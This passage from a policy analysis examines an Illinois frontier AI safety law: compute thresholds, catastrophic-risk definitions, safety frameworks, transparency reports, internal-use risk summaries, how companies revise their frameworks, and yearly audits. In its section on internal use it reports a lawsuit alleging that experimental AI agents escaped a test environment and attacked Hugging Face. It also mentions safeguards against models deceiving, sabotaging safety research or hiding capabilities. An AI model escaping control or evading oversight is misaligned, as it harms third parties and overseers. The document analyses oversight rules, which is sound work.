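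The Act does not exempt Chinese developers. It covers non-governmental companies of any nationality, and a company that publishes weights for anyone to download makes them available in Illinois. A state-owned company might argue that it is governmental, and the definition is unclear on this point. The leading Chinese models are not covered because they fall below the training compute threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a tenth of the threshold, and Nesov thought a shortage of training compute was a plausible reason why Chinese models have so few active parameters. Some newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, have no published estimate of training compute.

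DeepSeek-V4-Pro also shows that a model outside the Act can match one that it covers, using far less compute. It scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's index of model capability, against 147.1 for Grok 4, with about a fiftieth of the training compute. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two are best treated as roughly equal. DeepSeek had nine more months to improve its methods, and Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient. Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that evaluators hadn't found Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

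The delay is also short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at six to seven months for skills useful in cyberattacks.

### For and against a fixed threshold

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the Act will apply. Capabilities can be tested only once the model exists, and the state would have to decide which tests to trust. Compute also correlates loosely with capability. A high threshold spares universities and most small companies without a list of exceptions. California and New York use the same compute threshold, so a developer needs only one calculation. Connecticut has since used the same compute and revenue thresholds in a law that protects AI employees (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

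The main objection to the compute threshold is that it stays fixed while training methods improve. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that more efficient training may make such thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals. The Chamber of Progress, one of the trade groups that opposed SB 315, has warned that compute tests can catch harmless systems and miss smaller ones with real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. Some critics of SB 53 also fear a "regulatory cliff", where companies stay just below a threshold to avoid its duties, Brookings reported in *What is California's AI safety law?*. The worked example shows that a developer could easily do this, though a leading company would end up with a weaker model.

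The number of models above the threshold will also grow. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with many more models or keep raising the threshold.

Lowering the compute threshold would not solve the problem of efficient models. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that pose systemic risks, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls just below even that. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover many older and weaker models.

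The fixed threshold is most useful for identifying the companies that are likely to reach a dangerous capability first. Those companies spend the most on training, and the revenue test keeps the heaviest duties on them as the number of models grows. The threshold does much less to address the spread of the same capability to cheaper models a few months later. Illinois also made the threshold harder to revise than necessary. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). In Illinois, the Agency must report yearly from 2029, including recommended updates "if any", and only the legislature can change the threshold.

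### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk determines what a developer's framework and assessments must address, and it also affects which incidents the developer must report and which employee warnings the Act protects. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". It must be a risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

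- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough to meet the threshold. The words "storage" and "use" extend coverage to risks from models the developer has never released, including the risk that someone steals the weights. The Act sets no minimum probability, so each developer has to judge which risks are foreseeable and material.

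The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

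These limits exclude some serious dangers. If criminals use a model to attack a power grid but direct each step themselves, the cyberattack clause doesn't apply, even if thousands of people die. Help with conventional explosives doesn't count either. If an AI agent steals $5,000 from each of 300,000 people, the total is $1.5 billion, but its developer could argue that the thefts were separate incidents, because the Act doesn't define what counts as a single incident. Harm to one chatbot user, however severe, is far below the threshold.

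The Act then makes three exclusions. One is for risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This covers a recipe in a library book, but not one available only from another chatbot. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to a model that assembles scattered public facts into a working plan, because there may be no single source that contains anything similar.

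The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use. The last exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

The $1 billion threshold covers damage to tangible and intangible property, but a rule in the section on penalties excludes losses in the value of equity. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million of equipment and cut the value of a company's shares by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count, which is below the threshold.

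### When each duty starts

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Only the framework and audit duties have a later starting date.

| Starts | Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | File a disclosure statement, pay the fee and renew the statement every year | Large frontier developers |
| January 1, 2027 | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones must add risk summaries |
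| January 1, 2027 | Send summaries of risk assessments on internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers |
| January 1, 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
| January 1, 2027 | Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
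| January 1, 2027 | Respect the protections for covered employees and notify them of their rights | All frontier developers; large ones must also provide an anonymous channel |
| January 1, 2028 | Publish and follow a safety framework, review it yearly and publish material changes within 30 days | Large frontier developers |
| January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, if later | Hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report within 30 days of receiving it | Large frontier developers |
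| By January 1, 2029 | Produce the first yearly report on incidents and possible changes to the Act | The Agency |

Reports that give 2028 as the date for the whole law are wrong, and some law-firm summaries could lead readers to the same mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine placed "beginning January 1, 2028" at the start of a sentence that also lists transparency reports, incident reports and the disclosure statement, although its key takeaways give the correct effective date. Greenberg Traurig also gave the correct date, but ended with advice to prepare for "the 2028 implementation deadlines". Latham & Watkins's comparison chart lists the disclosure duty under 2027 and the framework and audit under 2028, but gives no starting date for the other duties. The firm also dated the signing to July 7, a day after Dougherty reported it. Wilson Sonsini described the schedule correctly.

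Throughout 2027, a large developer that releases a frontier model must summarise in its transparency report the risk assessments it made "pursuant to" its safety framework and the other steps it took to fulfil that framework, even though the Act doesn't require it to have a framework until 2028. This mismatch probably comes from the Senate's second amendment, which delayed the framework requirement but still required the transparency report from the date the Act takes effect.

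Most large developers can use the framework that California already requires. The Illinois definition covers any documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, whatever law or company policy led the developer to write them. A developer with no framework would seem to have nothing to summarise, but would still have to publish the rest of the transparency report.

The same gap affects enforcement. The penalty section lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and it has no separate starting date. Read literally, the section could apply in 2027 to a company that breaks a framework it wrote for California. The company would argue that the duty to comply begins in 2028, and a court would probably agree because the section on frameworks expressly gives that date.

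## What developers must publish and tell the state about risk

A large frontier developer must explain how it handles catastrophic risk. It must publish a safety framework for all its frontier models and a transparency report with each release, and it must send the Agency confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish a shorter transparency report. Illinois took all these requirements from California's SB 53, so what companies have done in California since January 2026 is the first evidence of how such requirements work.

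### The ten subjects of a safety framework

The Act requires each large developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten listed subjects, but it doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be.

Four of the subjects cover how a developer judges a model. The developer defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and explains how it tests whether a model has reached them. It may set several tiers, such as a lower one for a model that helps an experienced hacker work faster and a higher one for a model that can break into a well-defended network on its own. It describes the mitigations it applies based on the results, such as filters on dangerous answers or limits on who may use the model. It explains how it reviews the results and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". It also describes how it uses third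 parties to assess the risks and the mitigations.

The developer must also explain how it protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and its own staff, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If customers can use a model only through the company's own service, its weights are presumably still "unreleased", because no customer receives them. Otherwise, the duty to describe their protection would end for most commercial models when they went on sale.

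The remaining subjects deal with how the company runs itself:

- **Standards.** The developer describes how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The Act doesn't name any.
- **Governance.** It describes the internal practices that make sure staff carry out the framework. New York's original RAISE Act went further and required developers to designate senior compliance personnel, as Cooley noted, but the amended version dropped this.
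- **Internal use.** It explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it.
- **Updates.** It states what would lead it to revise the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

The Act requires a new report for any "substantially modified" model but does not define the phrase, so each developer sets its own standard for when an update requires one.

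The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists the same ten subjects in almost identical words. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists them too, but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. One general sentence on each subject might be enough in Illinois but would probably fail in New York. Most large developers will want one framework for all three states, so Illinois should benefit from New York's stricter wording without having adopted it.

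### Self-written rules with legal force

Each developer chooses its own thresholds, and the Act sets no minimum. A developer could set a threshold so high that none of its models would reach it for years. But the Act requires the developer to "implement" and "comply with" whatever it publishes. If a developer writes that it will not release a model above a certain threshold until outside experts have tested the safeguards, and then releases the model without those tests, it breaks the law even if the model never hurts anyone.

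The choice of verb therefore matters. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, ranks commitments by strength. "Must", "will" and plain statements of current practice rank highest, followed by "aim to" and "expect to", then "may" and "consider", and finally recommendations. One developer had promised that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated through red-teaming", meaning after testers had tried to defeat the safeguards. In a later version, it said only that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". A state could penalise a company for breaking the first promise, but the second, like the vague promise that the NYU Stern Center quoted, is almost impossible to break.

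Developers can also attach conditions to firm promises. Zhu found that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models when deciding on release. A company that used such a clause would still be complying with its framework.

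There is a reasonable case for these clauses, because a company that withholds a dangerous capability its rival already offers to everyone may lose customers without making anyone safer. But if every developer reserves the right to match its least careful competitor, one reckless release can lower the standard for the whole industry without any of the others breaking the law.

### Changing the framework

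A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end without any change. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California and New York have the same rules.

A developer can weaken a safeguard without state approval as long as it publishes the new text and gives a reason. Because it has 30 days to publish, a company could lower a requirement on the first of the month, release a model under the new rule on the tenth and publish the change at the end of the month. The attorney general could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes a replacement, but the Act doesn't settle the point.

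A justification also explains why a framework changed, not just what changed. Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold at AI that could substantially accelerate AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with the pace of 2020 to 2024. The 2025 version dropped the figure and used "historical rates" as the comparison. When the company announced that revision, it said it had "sharpened" its capability levels but did not mention that it had removed the threshold's only number.

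Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would satisfy this requirement automatically. This seems an easy improvement, since any company that edits a document can produce one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to this than the state laws, because it requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, but a company can meet that requirement with one line about a whole class of commitments.

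### What a developer publishes with each model

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party. Giving it to someone mainly for research, development or evaluation doesn't count, so a developer can let academics and testers work with a model before publishing the report. The California and New York laws have the same exception for development and evaluation but don't mention research.

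The basic report contains seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text, images or audio), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these is directly about danger, so a startup below the revenue threshold could comply with a one-page report that doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

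Large frontier developers must add summaries of four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps they took to fulfil the framework for that model

A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply. The law makes the omission visible but doesn't forbid it.

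The Act allows a developer to include all this in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. In these reports, which are often very long, companies describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The leading companies were publishing them before any state required it, so the rule saves them from writing the same material twice. California and New York have the same provision.

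Only Illinois requires the four summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". If each company published its results as structured data, a researcher could compare dozens of models automatically. But the Act doesn't define "machine-readable", so a company might argue that an ordinary PDF qualifies because software can extract the text.

A system card may not satisfy this extra requirement. The Act treats a developer that uses one as complying with the paragraphs that list the report's contents, but the rule on format is in a separate paragraph. A company would be safest publishing its usual system card with a data file of the summaries attached.

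### A cybersecurity threshold in practice

OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, shows how a threshold in a framework leads to a published report, and how the process can go wrong. OpenAI's framework, the Preparedness Framework, classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automatically finding and exploiting important software flaws.

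In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was treating a model as High in this area for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it couldn't rule this out and chose to be cautious. The card also described safeguards, such as letting users decide for each project which websites the model's coding agent could visit. Internet access can expose passwords or let a malicious page feed the agent instructions. The card thus covered the main things SB 53 requires: the assessment, its result and the steps that followed.

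The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

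OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It had explained in the system card that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but conceded to Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

That concession matters because the developer wrote the rule. If a company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model, the public can't use the framework to predict what the company will do. On the other hand, OpenAI published its interpretation, and its critics found the discrepancy by comparing two public documents, which is how a disclosure law is supposed to work. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and might also have to decide whether SB 53 covers GPT-5.3-Codex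 at all, since Epoch AI estimated that the original GPT-5 was below the compute threshold.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

A developer does not have to publish a transparency report on a model it never releases. But an unreleased model may be the company's most capable. Staff may give it wide access to the company's systems, and it may run without the safeguards the company would add for customers.

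California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over models of this kind. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet in July, and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

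The Act requires a large developer to send the Agency a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This provision doesn't itself require the developer to carry out assessments. That obligation has to come from the framework, which must describe how the developer assesses these risks. If the developer promises few assessments there, rather than one before each major internal use, it could have nothing to report for months.

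The summaries might not have revealed the danger to Hugging Face even if OpenAI had assessed it, because they cover only catastrophic risk. A company could conclude that its test environment might leak, judge that the likely damage would be far below the Act's thresholds, and leave the risk out of its summary.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. An expert told Fortune (2026) that part of the aim might be to prevent a catastrophe, but that the change could also hinder OpenAI's competitors and improve its standing with regulators and investors after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the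 proposal addresses a real gap, because monitoring could catch an escape that no one had predicted in an assessment.

The three states differ on who controls the schedule. In California, the developer chooses an alternative to the three-month rule and informs the state in writing. In New York, the developer must ask for one, and the office that administers the law must agree. In Illinois, the developer specifies the schedule and must inform both the Agency and the attorney general of it in writing, with updates "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". This wording leaves unclear whether the Agency must agree to the schedule or only to the updates. New York's sentence has an extra comma that makes its meaning clearer.

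The Agency must provide a confidential way to submit the summaries, only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the public can't obtain them under the state's Freedom of Information Act. Secrecy helps because a candid summary might describe a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and a company that expected its summary to be published would write less. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company warned the state about a risk or whether the state did anything about it. New York's office may pass summaries on to other government bodies, but the Illinois Act expressly allows such sharing only for reports of critical safety incidents.

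### False statements and redactions

Frontier developers of any size must not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents the Act requires, so it could apply to a blog post, an interview or testimony to a legislature.

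The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and a university later shows that it can. If the company had tested the model carefully and believed the results, the exception would cover its statement. If it had run no tests, its sincere belief wouldn't be enough, because the statement wasn't reasonable. If its own tests had found the danger, it couldn't claim good faith.

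The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. In a case like the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a developer that honestly misread its promise might escape liability for saying it had complied, but it could still be penalized for failing to comply.

California and New York have the same ban and the same exception. Anthropic argued for a similar national rule in December 2025, when it announced its framework for SB 53, and said lying about compliance should be explicitly illegal. Bonta's suit also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and failed to follow its own internal policies, but the title page of the complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. He may have preferred those laws because he wants a court to order changes at the company, whereas the remedy in SB 53 is a civil penalty.

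Developers may remove information from the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. For example, a company could withhold the questions it uses to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting, and keep the full version for five years. The rules are the same in all three states.

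The developer decides which redactions are necessary, and no one reviews the decision before publication. "Trade secrets" is the ground most open to abuse, since a company could try to use it to hide an embarrassing test result. The required explanation offers some protection, because readers can at least see that a result is missing. The redaction rule doesn't cover the summaries on internal use, because the developer doesn't publish them. But the developer writes those summaries, so it can leave out a detail with no sign to the Agency that anything is missing.

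### The companies' frameworks under SB 53

All five companies that are, or probably are, large frontier developers have published frameworks. Zhu collected all 43 public versions of the frameworks from the twelve developers that issued one after a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. He traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For each material change, he checked whether a reader could have learned of it from the company's own account of the revision.

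This method doesn't measure the quality of a framework. Zhu regarded a 2025 review by Stelling and colleagues as the most thorough assessment of quality. It scored twelve developers against 65 criteria. The reviewers had already observed that without a changelog, an outsider can't tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it.

The table shows Zhu's results for the latest revision he traced in full at each of the five companies, but omits a small later revision at Anthropic.

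| Company | Framework | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Changes the company clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 28 of 86 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 18 of 42 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 of 27 |
| Meta | Version 2 of its framework (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 27 of 81 |
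| xAI | Risk Management Framework (June 2026) | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Across revisions for which a company published an account, readers could not fully identify 64 percent of the material changes from that account. In about half of these cases, the company named the general class of commitment but not the particular change or its direction. In the rest, it mentioned nothing relevant. Companies failed to clearly announce 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

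Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure sounds worse than it is because it leaves out new commitments, which bring the share down to just under half. Meta's revision, for instance, was mostly additions. The count also gives trivial and major changes the same weight, and it treats a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakened.

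The coding has limits too. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round and most of the checks, and Zhu was the only human coder. The models' coding often differed from his on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. The unannounced share fell from 64 to 49 percent when he counted document sections instead of individual commitments. The broad finding holds despite these problems, but the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Zhu drew no conclusion about motives, and the people who write changelogs may simply be more interested in what they have added.

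SB 53 does not seem to have made revisions more transparent. The unannounced share was 60 percent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. There is also no sign that the threat of penalties led companies to abandon their promises faster, since the share of weakenings fell slightly, from 78 to 72 percent. Eight revisions are too few to establish either trend.

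Anthropic's revision is the most instructive because the company has otherwise been the most open. It is the only one of the developers that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five revisions of its policy. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the redline showed all five material changes. But Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. It explained at length why it was loosening promises to act alone, such as pausing development regardless of what its competitors did, but didn't mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

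Anthropic moved some of its commitments on security audits to another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53. It presents the two documents together as its approach to catastrophic risk. The compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic withdrew the first three from the website that hosts the framework. The changelog describes the changes, but the public can't compare it with the old texts. OpenAI also has a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published 13 months after version 2 of its Preparedness Framework.

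Illinois will inherit a legal problem when a company has both a compliance document and a better-known voluntary policy. The company might argue that the law requires it to follow only the compliance document. The Act's broad definition of a framework gives the state a good reply. Still, a company that wants to limit its legal exposure has an obvious reason to put its firm promises in the voluntary policy and its cautious ones in the compliance document.

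xAI's record raises the plainest question under the existing law. Its revision of June 2026 made 44 material changes by Zhu's count, more than half of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and he found no published explanation of any kind. SB 53 had by then required a justification for every material modification for nearly six months. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of a breach, and the company could point out that the statute leaves "material modification" undefined. It would be hard, though, to describe a revision of that size as immaterial.

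## What the yearly audit must check, and how it works

A large frontier developer writes its own safety framework, interprets it and decides what to redact. The yearly audit is the Act's main check on those decisions because it lets an outsider read the company's internal records. A single subsection sets out the whole procedure, and several published summaries misstate its scope.

### What the audit covers

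The yearly audit must check "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains only some of the Act's duties.

| Duty | Does the audit cover it? |
|---|---|
| Publish, follow and review a safety framework | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Yes |
| Send the Agency summaries of risk from internal use | Yes |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes |
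| Explain redactions and keep the full text | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | No |
| File a disclosure statement and pay the fee | No |
| Respect the protections for covered employees | No |

The yearly audit covers the developer's compliance with its own framework and some, but not all, of the Act's other requirements. Checking compliance with the framework will probably be most of the work, but a developer could follow its framework perfectly and still fail the audit by publishing a transparency report a month late. The NYU Stern Center's description of the audit, which mentions only the framework, is too narrow. Levi and colleagues described it too broadly as covering compliance with "the Act's obligations", as did Latham & Watkins, which wrote that the auditor assesses compliance with the Act's requirements.

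The audit's scope depends partly on what the developer writes in its framework. The framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents. If the developer promises in it to notify the state within 72 hours, a late report breaks the framework, and the auditor has to consider it. The same late report falls outside the audit if the framework mentions no deadline. A developer can therefore narrow its own audit by leaving the Act's other duties out of its framework.

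### Hiring the auditor

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the bill. The state doesn't license auditors or approve the choice.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. This wording doesn't expressly require those experts to work on the audit itself, although a firm that left them out would struggle to show competence. An accounting firm that brought in specialists could qualify, as could a small safety research group that had learned to audit.

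Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover planning, evidence and independence, but not how to check whether a company tested a model for biological risks as it promised. The NYU Stern Center suggested that the Agency could fill this gap with non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

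Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. This clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, or a developer that has invested in the auditor. It is less clear whether it rules out a firm that earns far more from advising the developer on tax or software than from the audit. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", and it has no separate ban on auditors selling other services to the developer. It also doesn't limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same firm, or stop an auditor from taking a job at the developer the month after the audit.

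The developer can't make the auditor's payment, or its size, depend on the results. A bonus for a clean report would be illegal. But the developer can hire a different firm the next year, so an auditor that wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.

### What the auditor can see

The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. These include unredacted versions of everything the developer published with redactions, so the auditor can judge whether each redaction was justified. Internal test results, records of release decisions and the summaries sent to the Agency should also count, since an auditor could hardly check compliance without them. The Act refers only to "materials" and doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or use the model.

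The developer may impose security rules to protect its trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can restrict note-taking and copying, make the auditor read documents on its premises and require confidentiality. Such rules make sense because a file that describes exactly how a model failed a test on nerve agents is dangerous, and an audit firm may be easier to hack than an AI company.

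But auditors normally keep evidence for their conclusions, and one who can't take notes has to rely on memory. The Act names no one to settle disputes about whether a restriction goes too far. The auditor's best protection is the report, which must describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed. An auditor who saw test summaries but never the underlying results can say so in the report, which the attorney general will receive.

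Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said that researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Unlike those researchers, an Illinois auditor will have a statutory right to see company information, but the Act doesn't set a minimum time for the audit.

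### The seven parts of the report

The auditor must produce a report that contains:

1. a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
2. any material deviations, with an explanation of each and the reasons for it, and any recommendations for better compliance
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
4. a list of the people involved in the audit
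5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
6. the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The Act doesn't define "substantially complied". Lawyers generally use the phrase for someone who has met the essential requirements despite minor defects. A developer that published a framework change on the 32nd day instead of the 30th would probably pass. In harder cases, the importance of the missed requirements matters more than how many were missed. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run twelve tests before each release, but skips only the one for biological weapons. A competent auditor should call the missing test a material deviation and might well conclude that the developer had not substantially complied.

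A favourable finding doesn't protect the developer from the attorney general. The penalty section applies to a large developer that fails to comply with its framework, and it doesn't include the word "substantially". The state could therefore seek a penalty for a breach that the auditor thought too small to change the overall result. After an unfavourable finding, the developer doesn't have to follow the recommendations, fix the fault by a certain date or withdraw a model. But it must publish a signed account of its breaches, which the attorney general could use as the starting point for a case.

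The assessment of internal controls gives the auditor the most room for judgement. Controls are the arrangements that make sure people do what the company has promised, such as a rule that no one can release a model until a named executive has signed off the safety tests. The Act expressly includes the "designation and empowerment" of senior personnel in this assessment, although nothing else in the Act requires a developer to designate any. The phrase appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as first introduced, which required the developer's safety protocol to name senior people responsible for compliance. Illinois seems to have adopted the check without including that requirement.

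Latham & Watkins advised developers to prepare for this part of the audit by considering measures such as a chief AI safety officer, board oversight, and written procedures for passing urgent warnings to senior managers. A developer that has none of these breaks no specific rule, but the audit could still be useful because the developer will have to publish the auditor's description of what is missing.

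The Act gives auditors instructions but penalizes only developers, for failing to have an audit performed "as required". If an auditor's report omitted the internal controls, the attorney general could seek a penalty only by arguing that the developer hadn't obtained the audit the Act requires.

### When the report comes out

A developer must publish a redacted version of the report and a high-level summary of the findings on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send the redacted report to the Agency and the attorney general. If the report arrives on October 15, 2028, the developer must publish it by November 14.

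The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must "annually retain" (hire) an auditor. A developer that hired its first auditor in December 2028 could argue that it had met the duty for that year, even if the report didn't arrive until the following summer. The developer's 30 days to publish begin only when it receives the report, so a long exchange of drafts would also cause delay. The first public audit could appear early in 2028 or well into 2029. A court might not tolerate extreme delay, since the Act requires the developer to have the audit performed as well as to hire an auditor.

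The Act doesn't define the period each audit covers either. This matters most in the first year, because the framework duty starts on the same day as the audit duty. An auditor who finished in February 2028 would have only a few weeks of compulsory compliance to examine. The other duties in Section 10 start in 2027, so the first audit could reasonably look back over that year's transparency reports, internal-use summaries and public statements.

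The developer publishes the summary, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to write or approve it. The developer could open with the finding of substantial compliance and put a serious deviation in the last line. But a summary that was misleading about the developer's compliance with its framework would break the ban on false statements. Readers can also compare the summary with the unredacted parts of the report.

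State officials receive the same redacted version. The Act lets them request the report, but the usual redactions still apply, so the request seems to add little. The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by the Agency or the attorney general from public records requests. Legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes hold these documents, perhaps after obtaining them in a lawsuit, but gave officials no direct right to demand them. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general see the full report on request.

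The developer must store the full audit report while "a frontier model is deployed" and for five years afterwards. Levi and colleagues take this to mean the life of the audited model. But the phrase isn't limited to the models the auditor examined, so a company that always has a frontier model on the market might have to keep every report indefinitely.

### What evidence would settle a promise

An auditor can use a company's internal records to establish many things that outsiders can't, such as whether the company ran a promised test before release, whether its published results match what its staff recorded, and whether a safeguard was running on the day the company said it was. How much the auditor can conclude from these records depends on how the company worded its promises.

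OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company loosen its safeguards after a competitor's release. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, which is a precise commitment, and must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, which is a vague one.

The promise of a public acknowledgement is easy to audit. The auditor would use approval records and the live system's settings to compare the safeguards OpenAI required before and after the competitor's release. If OpenAI had lowered a requirement because of that release, the auditor would check whether it had made a dated public statement.

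The promise about overall risk is much harder to audit. An auditor could ask for the written assessment, check that staff completed it before the change and see what evidence they used. If no assessment existed, OpenAI would have broken its promise, but if staff had written a short memo concluding that the added risk wasn't meaningful, OpenAI would have kept it, even if most outside experts disagreed. The framework gives no measure of "meaningfully", so the auditor would have little basis for finding the judgement wrong.

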